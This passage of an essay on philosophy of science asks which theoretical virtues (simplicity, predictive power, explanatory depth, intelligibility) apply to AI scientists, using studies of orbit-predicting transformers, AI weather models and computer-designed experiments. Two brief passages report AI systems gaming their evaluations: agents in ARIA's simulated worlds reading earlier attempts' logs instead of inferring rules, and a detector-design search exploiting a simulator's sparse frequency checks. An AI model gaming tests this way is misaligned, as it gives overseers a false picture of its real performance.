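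|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 1 + θ²/16 | 6 | 2.2% |
| 1 + θ²/16 + 0.00358 θ⁴ | 12 | 0.4% |
| 0.637 · K(sin(θ/2)) | 7 | practically zero |

K in the last row is the complete elliptic integral, a function that can't be written in terms of ordinary algebra and trigonometry. If the user lets the program treat K as a single symbol, the exact law takes only 7 symbols, and the 12-symbol formula drops off the curve because it is both longer and less accurate. If the user leaves K out, the program can only offer approximations that get longer as they get more accurate.

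So people make two decisions about simplicity when they set up such a program. They choose the building blocks, which determine which formulas will be short, and they choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. Popular programs can automate the second choice by finding the point on the curve where an extra symbol brings the sharpest drop in error. An engineer who needs the period to within 3 per cent should take the 6-symbol formula, but someone looking for the law behind the motion should keep searching among longer, more accurate ones.

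### Which reasons apply to a machine?

A computer can store a formula with a million terms as reliably as one with three, so a machine has no reason to prefer simple theories for being easy to remember or to calculate by hand. Saving computation is a reason to prefer them, but it becomes a weaker one as hardware gets faster.

Every learner with finite data needs protection against overfitting, because even one with unlimited memory and speed would still have to distinguish the pattern from the noise. It could do so by favoring some hypotheses over others instead of strictly limiting which ones it considers, and the hypotheses it favors need not look simple to a person.

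The requirement becomes less strict as data accumulate. Sterkenburg's guarantee depends on roughly the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. An artificial scientist with 20,000 patient records could therefore meet the same standard of reliability as a hospital team with 200 while using a class of hypotheses whose VC dimension is about a hundred times higher. If it proposed a much more complicated theory of the disease, that alone would not show that it valued simplicity less than the team did.

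## How far can predictive power carry a science by itself?

Predictive power is how accurately a theory forecasts observations not used to build it. Humans and machines should be able to share this virtue easily, because a forecast succeeds or fails regardless of who made it. If a machine's theory of a disease forecast patients' outcomes better than a hospital's own theory, the hospital could accept it for its predictions, even if it was too complicated for any doctor to follow.

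### An oracle that explains nothing

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They think it would revolutionize science, but that scientists would still want to understand how it reached its predictions. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) describe an oracle that can also supply a vaccine or a proof on request. They think we should use its answers. But nobody in a world that relied on it could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on if they lost the oracle.

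A follower of van Fraassen could reply that Krenn and Champion's oracle already achieves the aim of science, since all its claims about observable events are true. On this view, the scientists' dissatisfaction is a fact about them rather than evidence that the oracle lacks anything.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagined giving a spaceship design to an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but can't explain it. The oracle could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't design the ship or show engineers how to prevent the explosion. They could ask about other designs one at a time, but there are usually far too many to check. A protein 100 amino acids long, for example, can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences, and someone who had asked a billion questions a second since the Big Bang would have asked fewer than 10²⁷.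 Even with a very fast oracle, people would need some way to choose which questions to ask, and a theory of why designs fail is one way to do that.

Heidari and Mohseni's oracle avoids this problem because it returns the vaccine itself, but its users lose their independence. They also have no way to notice a mistake, which matters for real systems because, unlike the oracle, they make mistakes. We can judge a real system only by its past predictions, and Heidari and Mohseni point out that a system that is more accurate than human researchers may not stay accurate in new domains.

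### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasts are often probabilities, which can be scored once the outcome is known. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means the forecast was closer to the outcome.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

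q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting q. A rule that uses the plain distance between p and o isn't proper, because someone who believes the probability is 0.7 would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and a better score, 0.30, from reporting 1.

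Here two models forecast whether each of five compounds will kill a bacterium:

| Compound | Did it work? | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.14 | 0.21 |

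Both models favored the correct outcome for four of the five compounds, but A has the better average because B was certain of the wrong outcome for compound 5. Without compound 5, the averages would be 0.08 for A and 0.01 for B. If compound 5 belongs to an unfamiliar chemical family and the testers had tried only familiar ones, they would have chosen B and could not have detected the problem from the scores.

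### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained why scientists are more impressed by a successful prediction than by a theory built to fit known data. Suppose there are a hundred measurements. One scientist, the accommodator, builds a theory from all of them. Another, the predictor, builds hers from the first fifty and then correctly forecasts the rest, so both theories fit all hundred.

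The accommodator may have overfitted the errors in her measurements, and we can't tell from her good fit whether she did. The predictor could have overfitted her first fifty measurements too, but then she would probably have predicted the other fifty wrongly, because the same errors wouldn't recur. Her success is therefore evidence that she found the pattern.

On this account, prediction has no special value in itself. If we know that the accommodator guarded against overfitting, for example by penalizing extra parameters, her theory may be the better one, since she based it on twice as much data. Prediction is most useful when we can't see how a theory was produced, as is often the case with a neural network. The argument doesn't depend on memory, speed or taste, so successful prediction is an evidential virtue for machines as much as for people.

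The argument assumes that the predictor had only one attempt. Suppose a test consists of ten yes-or-no forecasts. A theory whose forecasts are random guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. But if an artificial scientist tries a thousand such theories on the same test, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. So to judge a perfect score, we need to know how many theories the artificial scientist tried.

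### When the answer is in the training data

Hitchcock and Sober's predictor knew which fifty measurements she had used, but developers of a large language model often can't tell whether a particular result appears in its training text. If it does, the model may be reproducing the result rather than predicting it.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't help much. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reviews evidence from economics and finance that models recall past figures even when researchers tell them to use only information available by an earlier date. One study it cites, by Li and colleagues, found that such an instruction still left a 52 per cent gap between simulated and true ignorance.

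Restricting what the model can look up leaves a similar gap. *IdeaScientist* (2026) presents a system that proposes research ideas using only papers from before January 1, 2026, and compares those ideas with later papers. Its developers acknowledge that the underlying models could still have learned about later work in training. To check, they gave each of five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained.

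Researchers can also search the answers for signs of leakage. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) does this with a prompt that flags an answer only if it names, word for word, a system that came out after the cut-off date. The prompt does not flag a correct prediction just for matching the later paper. This avoids penalizing a model that reasoned its way to the right answer, but a model that recalled the result but not the system's name would also pass.

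### Models trained only on old texts

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch only on texts written before a chosen date. A model trained on nothing written after 1900 can't have learned quantum theory from its training data, so if it proposed the theory, that would look like a discovery.

GPT-1900 is a small language model trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text. Its developer then trained it to work out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot bodies, or radioactive decay. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The score means little without a comparison with people or modern models on the same questions. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained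 on text from before Einstein's 1905 papers, which covers Planck's early work but not special relativity.

Even a high score on these tasks would not amount to rediscovering quantum theory, because explaining why an old theory fails is easier than finding its replacement. The developer also chose these observations with hindsight, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many unexplained results mattered.

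Later text also gets into the training data. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Yet *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie can correctly name the US president in 1936, Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933. The same paper mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". If Talkie proposed a theory from the 1930s, nobody could be confident that it had worked the theory out rather than learned it from later text.

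A model trained on old books can still pick up later knowledge. Scanned books can contain library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by later editors, and modern models often write or grade the examples used to turn a model into a chatbot. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent both kinds of leak in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cut-off. They filtered out the later additions and built the model's practice answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages. They then measured how well various models predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The history models did worse on events after their cut-off, while a modern model showed little change. This is good evidence that the cut-off works on the whole, but a single stray page about relativity could still spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

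Clean models are also weak, partly because there is so little old text to train them on. On a school science test where guessing gets about 25 per cent, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent and GPT-1900 scored 23.9, while a smaller modern model scored 51.6. The test is somewhat unfair to models with no knowledge of modern science, but with scores this low, their failure to rediscover something is little evidence of what a stronger system could do.

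Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that finding patterns in data is enough, arguing that it can't account for discoveries such as general relativity, for which Einstein had little observational data. He may be right about Einstein, but he is arguing from one historical case. A strong model trained only on data from before a discovery would provide a better test.

Other researchers avoid the problem by inventing worlds that no book describes. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), a model has to find, formulate, apply and review the principles of an unfamiliar physics. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, puts AI agents into simulated worlds with hidden rules (ARIA, 2026). In early runs, agents with access to old logs or shared folders sometimes inspected previous attempts instead of working out the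 rules, so even an invented world needs protection from leaks. The most secure test is to record a forecast before anyone runs the experiment, though everyone then has to wait for the result.

### Accurate orbits and wrong laws

Even without data leakage, a system that predicts excellently may still have learned something very different from the law behind the data. Kepler's ellipses gave astronomers good predictions of where planets would be, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to the moon and to falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (ICML 2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues investigated whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

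A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, learned to predict the next positions of planets from ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at intervals of either a week or six months. The transformer had 109 million parameters. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

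The researchers then gave the network the new task of predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, so a network that already used the law should need few examples. They trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described the network's force predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

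| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Three of the five formulas omit distance. For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

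This control shows that the procedure can find the law when the force predictions are good enough. When they are poor, a search for formulas may return a different nonsensical formula each time, so five different formulas don't show that the network contains five different laws. It is safer to conclude that the network didn't use Newton's law when it would have helped.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that such networks instead learn just enough for their original task. The researchers took networks that could predict legal moves in the board game Othello and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one.

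Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the forces at ten of them, and had to predict the forces at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. The instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, and newer models may well do better.

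Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's setup. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

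When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it was given only two, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they give a planet's location and how fast it is moving.

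But the network that encoded ellipses made the better predictions, because using a hundred positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would have chosen Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in unfamiliar situations, which is reasonable, though they describe it as speculation. If a second star passed close to the planet, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, but one could still calculate it by adding the forces from the two stars.

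Their fix also relied on already knowing the law. They limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Someone investigating an unknown law would not know either of these things.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, object that papers in which AI "rediscovers" Newton's laws have had little impact on astronomy, where progress depends mainly on new observations. This criticism is fair if such papers are taken as a picture of how research works. But these experiments test whether the network learned the right law, and researchers could see that it had missed the law because they already knew it.

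### Storms stronger than the training data

A network that predicts well without the right law may cause no trouble while conditions stay familiar, but weather conditions don't always stay familiar. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and several match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on average scores while using a fraction of the computing power.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the AI weather model FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained only on weaker storms couldn't forecast the strongest ones accurately. A forecaster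 who compared the average scores would have had no reason to avoid that version, and a city in the path of a Category 5 storm could have prepared for a much weaker one.

That experiment created the gap in the data deliberately. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues studied real record-breaking weather in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). For record heat, cold and wind, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had larger errors at nearly all forecast ranges than the physics-based model of the European weather centre. They underestimated how hot the heat records would be, and the error grew with the margin by which the old record fell. These AI models date from about 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the physics-based model has an advantage in principle, because its equations for the movement of air and heat still apply when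 a temperature has no precedent. (It also contains approximations that scientists tuned to past weather, so the advantage isn't complete.)

### Can better data or built-in physics close the gap?

Defenders of prediction can reply that these failures come from particular training methods. Broader data would leave fewer unfamiliar cases, experiments would expose false patterns, and hybrid models could combine learning from data with known physics.

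The cyclone study partly supports the case for broader data. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, presumably because it had learned from other oceans. But data from other oceans can't include a storm stronger than any on record. Developers could simulate such storms with a physics-based model, but they would then be relying on the simulator's physics. More data also doesn't always lead a network to the underlying law. Ten million simulated solar systems weren't enough in the orbital experiments, and Liu and colleagues found diminishing returns when they gave a similar network more data to learn which positions are close together.

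Experiments help in a different way. A falling barometer predicts storms, so a model trained only on weather records might forecast a storm if someone sealed the barometer in a box and pumped out some air. Running that experiment once would expose the mistake. AI agents that can run their own experiments therefore have an important advantage over models that only receive data, at least in chemistry or in a simulated world. In astronomy and meteorology, many experiments are impossible because nobody can rearrange the planets or strengthen a hurricane.

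Hybrid models have the best results so far. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), Kochkov and colleagues combined a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere with learned components. Their model, NeuralGCM, was competitive with the best weather forecasting systems and could also simulate decades of climate, but they report that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The built-in physics covers only part of what happens in the atmosphere, and the learned part depends on past data.

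Better tests can at least show where a model's predictions fail. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) criticizes evaluations that reduce a model's performance to one average. Its benchmark covers 8 kinds of physical dynamics and 25 test conditions, some of them outside the range of the training data. A model that passed under all 25 conditions would deserve more trust than one with a good average, but it could still fail under conditions that the benchmark does not cover.

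Prediction can support a precise claim within the range that a test covers. Suppose a system makes 300 forecasts about cases chosen at random from some source, and all of them come true. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of cases from that source. The calculation is the same for a neural network and a physicist, because it doesn't require us to know how either one works.

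The 300 successes put no limit on how often it could fail on cases from elsewhere. Human theories have the same problem, as astronomers found when Newton's theory failed to account for Mercury's orbit after nearly two centuries of success. To trust a forecast in new conditions, we need a reason to think that whatever made the earlier forecasts succeed still applies, and the record alone can't supply that reason.

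## What is explanatory depth, and does it need a human audience?

Explanatory depth is the range of changed conditions under which an explanation stays correct. A deep explanation seems to give us a reason to trust a theory in new conditions, which a forecasting record can't do. But people also find deep explanations satisfying, and if that were the whole point of depth, an artificial scientist would have little use for it.

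### Hitchcock and Woodward's account

Suppose a gardener finds that each extra litre of water makes a plant grow 2 centimetres taller, and that each extra spoonful of fertilizer adds 1 centimetre. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use a rule like this as an example of a shallow explanation. The gardener can use it to work out how tall the plant would have grown with more water, even though the rule has exceptions and isn't a law of nature.

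They call a rule invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on one of its variables. An intervention is a change that affects the outcome only through that variable. Watering the plant with a jet strong enough to damage it doesn't count, because the damage also affects the plant's height.

Some reliable rules fail this requirement. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring rain, for example, so a falling barometer doesn't explain the rain it predicts. Among rules that meet the requirement, one gives a deeper explanation than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions. The gardener's rule fails if someone pours a whole summer's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants take up and use water would cover that case too, so it would explain the plant's height more deeply.

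Hitchcock and Woodward think the most important way to deepen an explanation is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies is h = 4.9t², where h is the height in metres and t is the time in seconds. An object dropped from 19.6 metres takes 2 seconds to land. On Mars the same fall takes about 3.2 seconds, and Galileo's law can't account for the difference because it has no term for the planet. Newton's laws can, because they include the planet's mass and radius, and they also explain why the number in Galileo's law is 4.9.

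Hitchcock and Woodward also require a rule to hold throughout some unbroken range around the actual values, which excludes formulas that are correct only at scattered points. If the true law is the straight line y = x, the earlier curves that meet it only at the three measured points don't explain anything.

### A mole of carbon dioxide

Hitchcock and Woodward mention, without working it through, that van der Waals's equation for gases is deeper than the ideal gas law. The ideal gas law for one mole of gas is

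P = RT / V

where P is the pressure, V is the volume, T is the temperature and R is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract each other. Van der Waals corrected both assumptions:

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The constant b represents the space the molecules take up, and a represents the strength of their attraction. For carbon dioxide, with litres and atmospheres as units, b is about 0.0427 and a is about 3.59.

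Now put one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 K, which is a warm room temperature. The ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres. In van der Waals's equation, the smaller available volume raises this to 25.7, and the attraction then takes off 3.6, which leaves 22.1. Moving a piston to change the volume is an intervention, so we can compare the two equations as the piston moves:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals's equation | Difference |
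|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.985 atm | 0.981 atm | 0.4% |
| 1 litre | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm | 11% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

Real carbon dioxide follows van der Waals's figures more closely. In 25 litres the molecules are so far apart that their size and attraction hardly matter, and either equation works. As the gas gets denser, van der Waals's equation still roughly holds, while the ideal gas law does not. The percentage difference between their results also grows as the gas gets colder. Because van der Waals's equation includes a, we can also use it to calculate how the pressure would change if the molecules attracted each other more strongly, a question we can't even express with the ideal gas law.

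Van der Waals's equation has limits too. At 300 K, it gives a slightly lower pressure when carbon dioxide is compressed from 0.14 litres to 0.12. The pressure of real carbon dioxide doesn't fall, because some of the gas has started to turn into liquid.

Depth is different from accuracy, although van der Waals's equation has more of both here. An engineer could take a thousand measurements between 0.9 and 1.1 litres and fit a curve that is more accurate than van der Waals's equation in that range but can't be used at half a litre. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, rules derived directly from data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. The neural network that encoded ellipses had a similar advantage over the one that encoded gravitational force. Scientists who reward a machine only for accuracy on familiar cases will therefore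 sometimes steer it away from depth.

### Kitcher's alternative

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a different measure. In his view, science explains by unifying, which means deriving many facts from the same few patterns of argument. Newton's theory explains so well because one pattern, finding the forces and calculating the motion, covers falling apples, the moon and the tides.

Newton's theory does well on both accounts, since it applies to many things and holds under many interventions. But the accounts can disagree, because Kitcher counts how many different phenomena a theory covers, while Hitchcock and Woodward ask how much someone could change a single system before the theory failed. They imagine two neural circuits, one present in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. The rules for both circuits might hold under exactly the same interventions.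 The rules for the widespread circuit unify more, so Kitcher's account seems to make them the better explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward's account makes the two sets of rules equally deep, which seems right, since rules don't explain a snail's behaviour any better because humans have the same circuit.

Another of their examples is the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 3 K everywhere in the universe. This generalization has enormous scope, but it isn't clear that anyone could intervene on it, and slightly different conditions in the early universe would have made it false. Kitcher could answer that the uniform temperature is a fact for cosmologists to explain, and that he never meant to count it as a pattern of argument.

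Hitchcock and Woodward's objection about degrees of explanation is harder to answer. Suppose a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Kitcher rejects the pills as an explanation because a single pattern, that males don't become pregnant, covers every man, whether or not he takes them. But if a less unified explanation is no explanation, then Galileo's law stopped explaining anything once Newton published his more unified theory. Hitchcock and Woodward can reject the pills without rejecting Galileo's law, because the man still wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

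Kitcher's account handles explanations that involve no possible intervention better than Hitchcock and Woodward's does. Physicists can derive the stability of planetary orbits from the number of dimensions of space, but nobody can change that number. Hitchcock and Woodward accept such cases and suggest treating them as non-causal explanations, which still answer a question about what would be different if conditions were different.

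Neither account mentions a human reader, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a definition of unification that a computer can apply. It compares the probability that a theory gives to several observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one separately:

unification = average of log [ P(x₁, x₂, …) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …) ]

Suppose that, according to a theory, the barometer falls on half of all days and it rains on exactly those days. The probability of both is 1/2, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the theory scores 1 bit. A theory on which the two are independent scores 0.

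This example also exposes a weakness in the definition. The theory gets its full score for a bare correlation, even though moving the needle can't make it rain. An artificial scientist that used only this measure would have no reason to look for the fall in air pressure that causes both events, so it would also need a measure based on interventions.

### Intelligibility

A chemist who looks at van der Waals's equation can see that halving the volume quadruples the attraction term but only about doubles the other. So at moderate pressures, a real gas's pressure falls further below the ideal value as its volume shrinks. A student seeing the equation for the first time would have to put in numbers to find this out. The equation has the same range for both, so its depth is the same, but it is more intelligible to the chemist.

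The idea comes from *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), which calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without calculating exactly. Which theories qualify depends on the context and can change over time. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin thought that physicists understood a subject only if they could build a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory could not meet that requirement, and physicists now find theories intelligible that would have baffled him. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt's later book adds that the qualities scientists find helpful in a theory depend on their skills.

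Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, apply the criterion to theories that machines produce. They argue that a mathematical theory is intelligible to someone to the extent that they know the mathematics and the concepts it connects. A machine could therefore give people an intelligible theory without revealing its internal representations, just as physicists don't submit brain scans with their papers. But the machine would have to use concepts its readers share, or define new ones in terms they already know.

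Deciding whether a theory is intelligible to the machine itself is much harder. Krenn and Champion admire the criterion because it doesn't mention humans, but they found the phrase "without performing exact calculations" difficult to apply to AI. For a chemist, glancing at an equation is different from working through it, but a computer calculates in both cases. A neural network that predicts a rise in pressure has carried out perhaps billions of exact multiplications, though it may never have solved van der Waals's equation. We could call that a glance because the network skipped the equation, or a calculation because all it did was calculate.

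The criterion can also seem to require something a machine doesn't need. A pocket calculator can find the pressure in a fraction of a second. A program could solve the equation for a million volumes and then report that the pressure rises under compression. It would derive every consequence the chemist can see, but only by exact calculation. Krenn and Champion responded by turning the criterion into one about teaching, which belongs with the tests of machine understanding discussed later.

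Another possible response is that a theory is intelligible to a user if the user can work out its main consequences with far less work than a full calculation would take. Someone who knows that energy is conserved can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine with a thousand gears without working out how any gear turns. A computer that checks for conservation of energy also avoids a long simulation, and we can count the steps it saves. Machines can meet this version of the criterion, but the definition still refers to a user, because what counts as a saving depends on the user's resources and on which shortcuts it knows.

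Depth depends only on the theory and the world. Van der Waals's equation would hold over the same range of volumes even if there were no chemists. Interests can still affect how someone ranks two explanations by depth when neither one's range contains the other's. If one equation works from 0.2 to 25 litres and another from 0.05 to 0.5 litres, we can't rank them by counting volumes, because both ranges contain infinitely many. A maker of high-pressure cylinders might reasonably choose the second, but the maker's interests can't extend the range of either equation.

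### Designs that people could generalize

The physicist Mario Krenn has used computers to design experiments for more than a decade, and only some of his results have been intelligible. One early program searched for quantum-optics experiments by randomly combining lasers, crystals and other parts. Its designs worked, but they were long sequences of parts, and physicists sometimes needed weeks or months to understand why a design worked.

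*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) presents Theseus, a program that replaces the list of parts with a graph. Each point is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a source that can send a pair of photons down the two paths it connects. A line's colour gives a property of the photons, such as polarization, and its weight gives the strength of the source. To find what happens when every detector registers one photon, a physicist looks for sets of lines that touch each point exactly once.

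Theseus starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights until the experiment produces the desired quantum state. It then removes lines one at a time until only those necessary for the design remain. After each removal, it readjusts the weights and checks that the result is still close enough to the target.

The team used Theseus to look for a way to produce a six-photon state in which every photon gives the same result, out of three possible results. Earlier work had proved that this kind of experiment can't produce the state perfectly. Theseus started with 135 lines and found a small graph in which each of the three wanted outcomes has weight w and a single unwanted one has weight w³. Quantum probabilities are proportional to the squares of these weights. If w is 0.1, the wanted outcomes contribute 0.01 each and the unwanted one 0.000001, so about one result in 30,000 is unwanted.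 A smaller w reduces the error further but makes the experiment succeed less often.

The physicists could see from the graph how to extend the trick to more photons or more possible results by finding the unwanted sets of lines and giving those sets extra factors of w. Krenn and colleagues did this without further calculation, and they cite de Regt's criterion to claim that they had gained understanding. In another design, two unwanted events had opposite signs and cancelled each other, and the team also extended this idea to a whole family of states.

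The claim is convincing because the team produced new designs from the idea, which they could hardly have done by copying the first one. But the people who found the graphs easy to read had invented this use of them, and the paper doesn't test whether other physicists found them equally clear. Theseus's speed also helped, because it made it practical to remove lines repeatedly. Theseus found 76 of 81 target states in two hours, while the earlier search had found 51 in 150 hours of computing. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes a successor, PyTheus, that uses graphs in the same way.

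### Designs that people could not explain

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that come from events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States find them by sending laser light along two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms and measuring tiny differences in the arms' lengths. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used an algorithm to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. They gave it a grid of optical parts with up to several hundred adjustable numbers, such as distances and reflectivities, and the search used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

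The search found at least 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. The comparison was fair to the human design because the team first optimized more than 50 of Voyager's parameters. The best design for observing the aftermath of colliding neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimized Voyager, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large.

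These results come from calculation, and nobody has built the detectors. Some simplified designs had far too much noise from heat in their mirrors until the team changed the permitted distances. The search could also exploit the simulator. If the researchers tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced detectors that were sensitive at those frequencies but not between them. Testing at 100 frequencies solved the problem. Hitchcock and Woodward reject formulas for the same flaw, being right only at scattered points.

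Accounts differ on how well people understand the designs. In the 2023 paper, Krenn and colleagues wrote that they could explain the physical principles of three simplified designs. In all three, lasers feed the arms from the side, which is unusual. But in 2026 Krenn and Champion wrote that after half a year of analysis "we were not able to understand the underlying big picture".

The two statements may be compatible. The team could identify what many of the parts do. In the design for observing supernovae, for example, they gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass so that light could no longer push them. They learned that the push amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but the noise only a little. They apparently lacked an idea like the extra factors of w, which would let them design the next detector without another search.

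This makes the detectors a good test of the distinction between depth and intelligibility. The simulator applies established optics, which covers a huge range of possible changes to the mirrors and lasers. So the designs have a deep explanation, in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, for anyone who can run the calculation. But like the oracle that tests spaceship designs, the simulator handles one case at a time, and people can't foresee the results.

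Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone can follow a neural network's workings if scientists can verify its output independently. The same reasoning supports using the detector algorithm's designs, although the algorithm isn't a neural network. But the verification isn't yet fully independent, because the search and the reported results rely on the same simulator, so an error in it would affect both. Building a detector would show whether its design performs as calculated, but it wouldn't make the design intelligible.

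### An inquirer with unlimited computation

If optics already explains the detectors, perhaps the big picture that Krenn and his colleagues wanted is only a comfort for people who can't calculate fast enough. The same suspicion applies to whole sciences. Biology and economics use concepts about wholes rather than their parts, such as nation states rather than individual people, to use an example from Clarke (2016). A philosopher might argue that a powerful enough inquirer would need neither science:

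1. Cells and markets consist of particles, and the laws of physics govern how the particles move.
2. An inquirer with unlimited computation, who knew those laws and the state of every particle, could calculate everything that physics allows anyone to predict about a cell or a market.
3. The point of higher-level explanations is to predict such things more cheaply.
4. So this inquirer would need no higher-level explanations.

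The argument imagines an inquirer like the all-knowing intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. If the argument works, higher-level explanations are only pragmatic, because such an inquirer would have no reason to use them.

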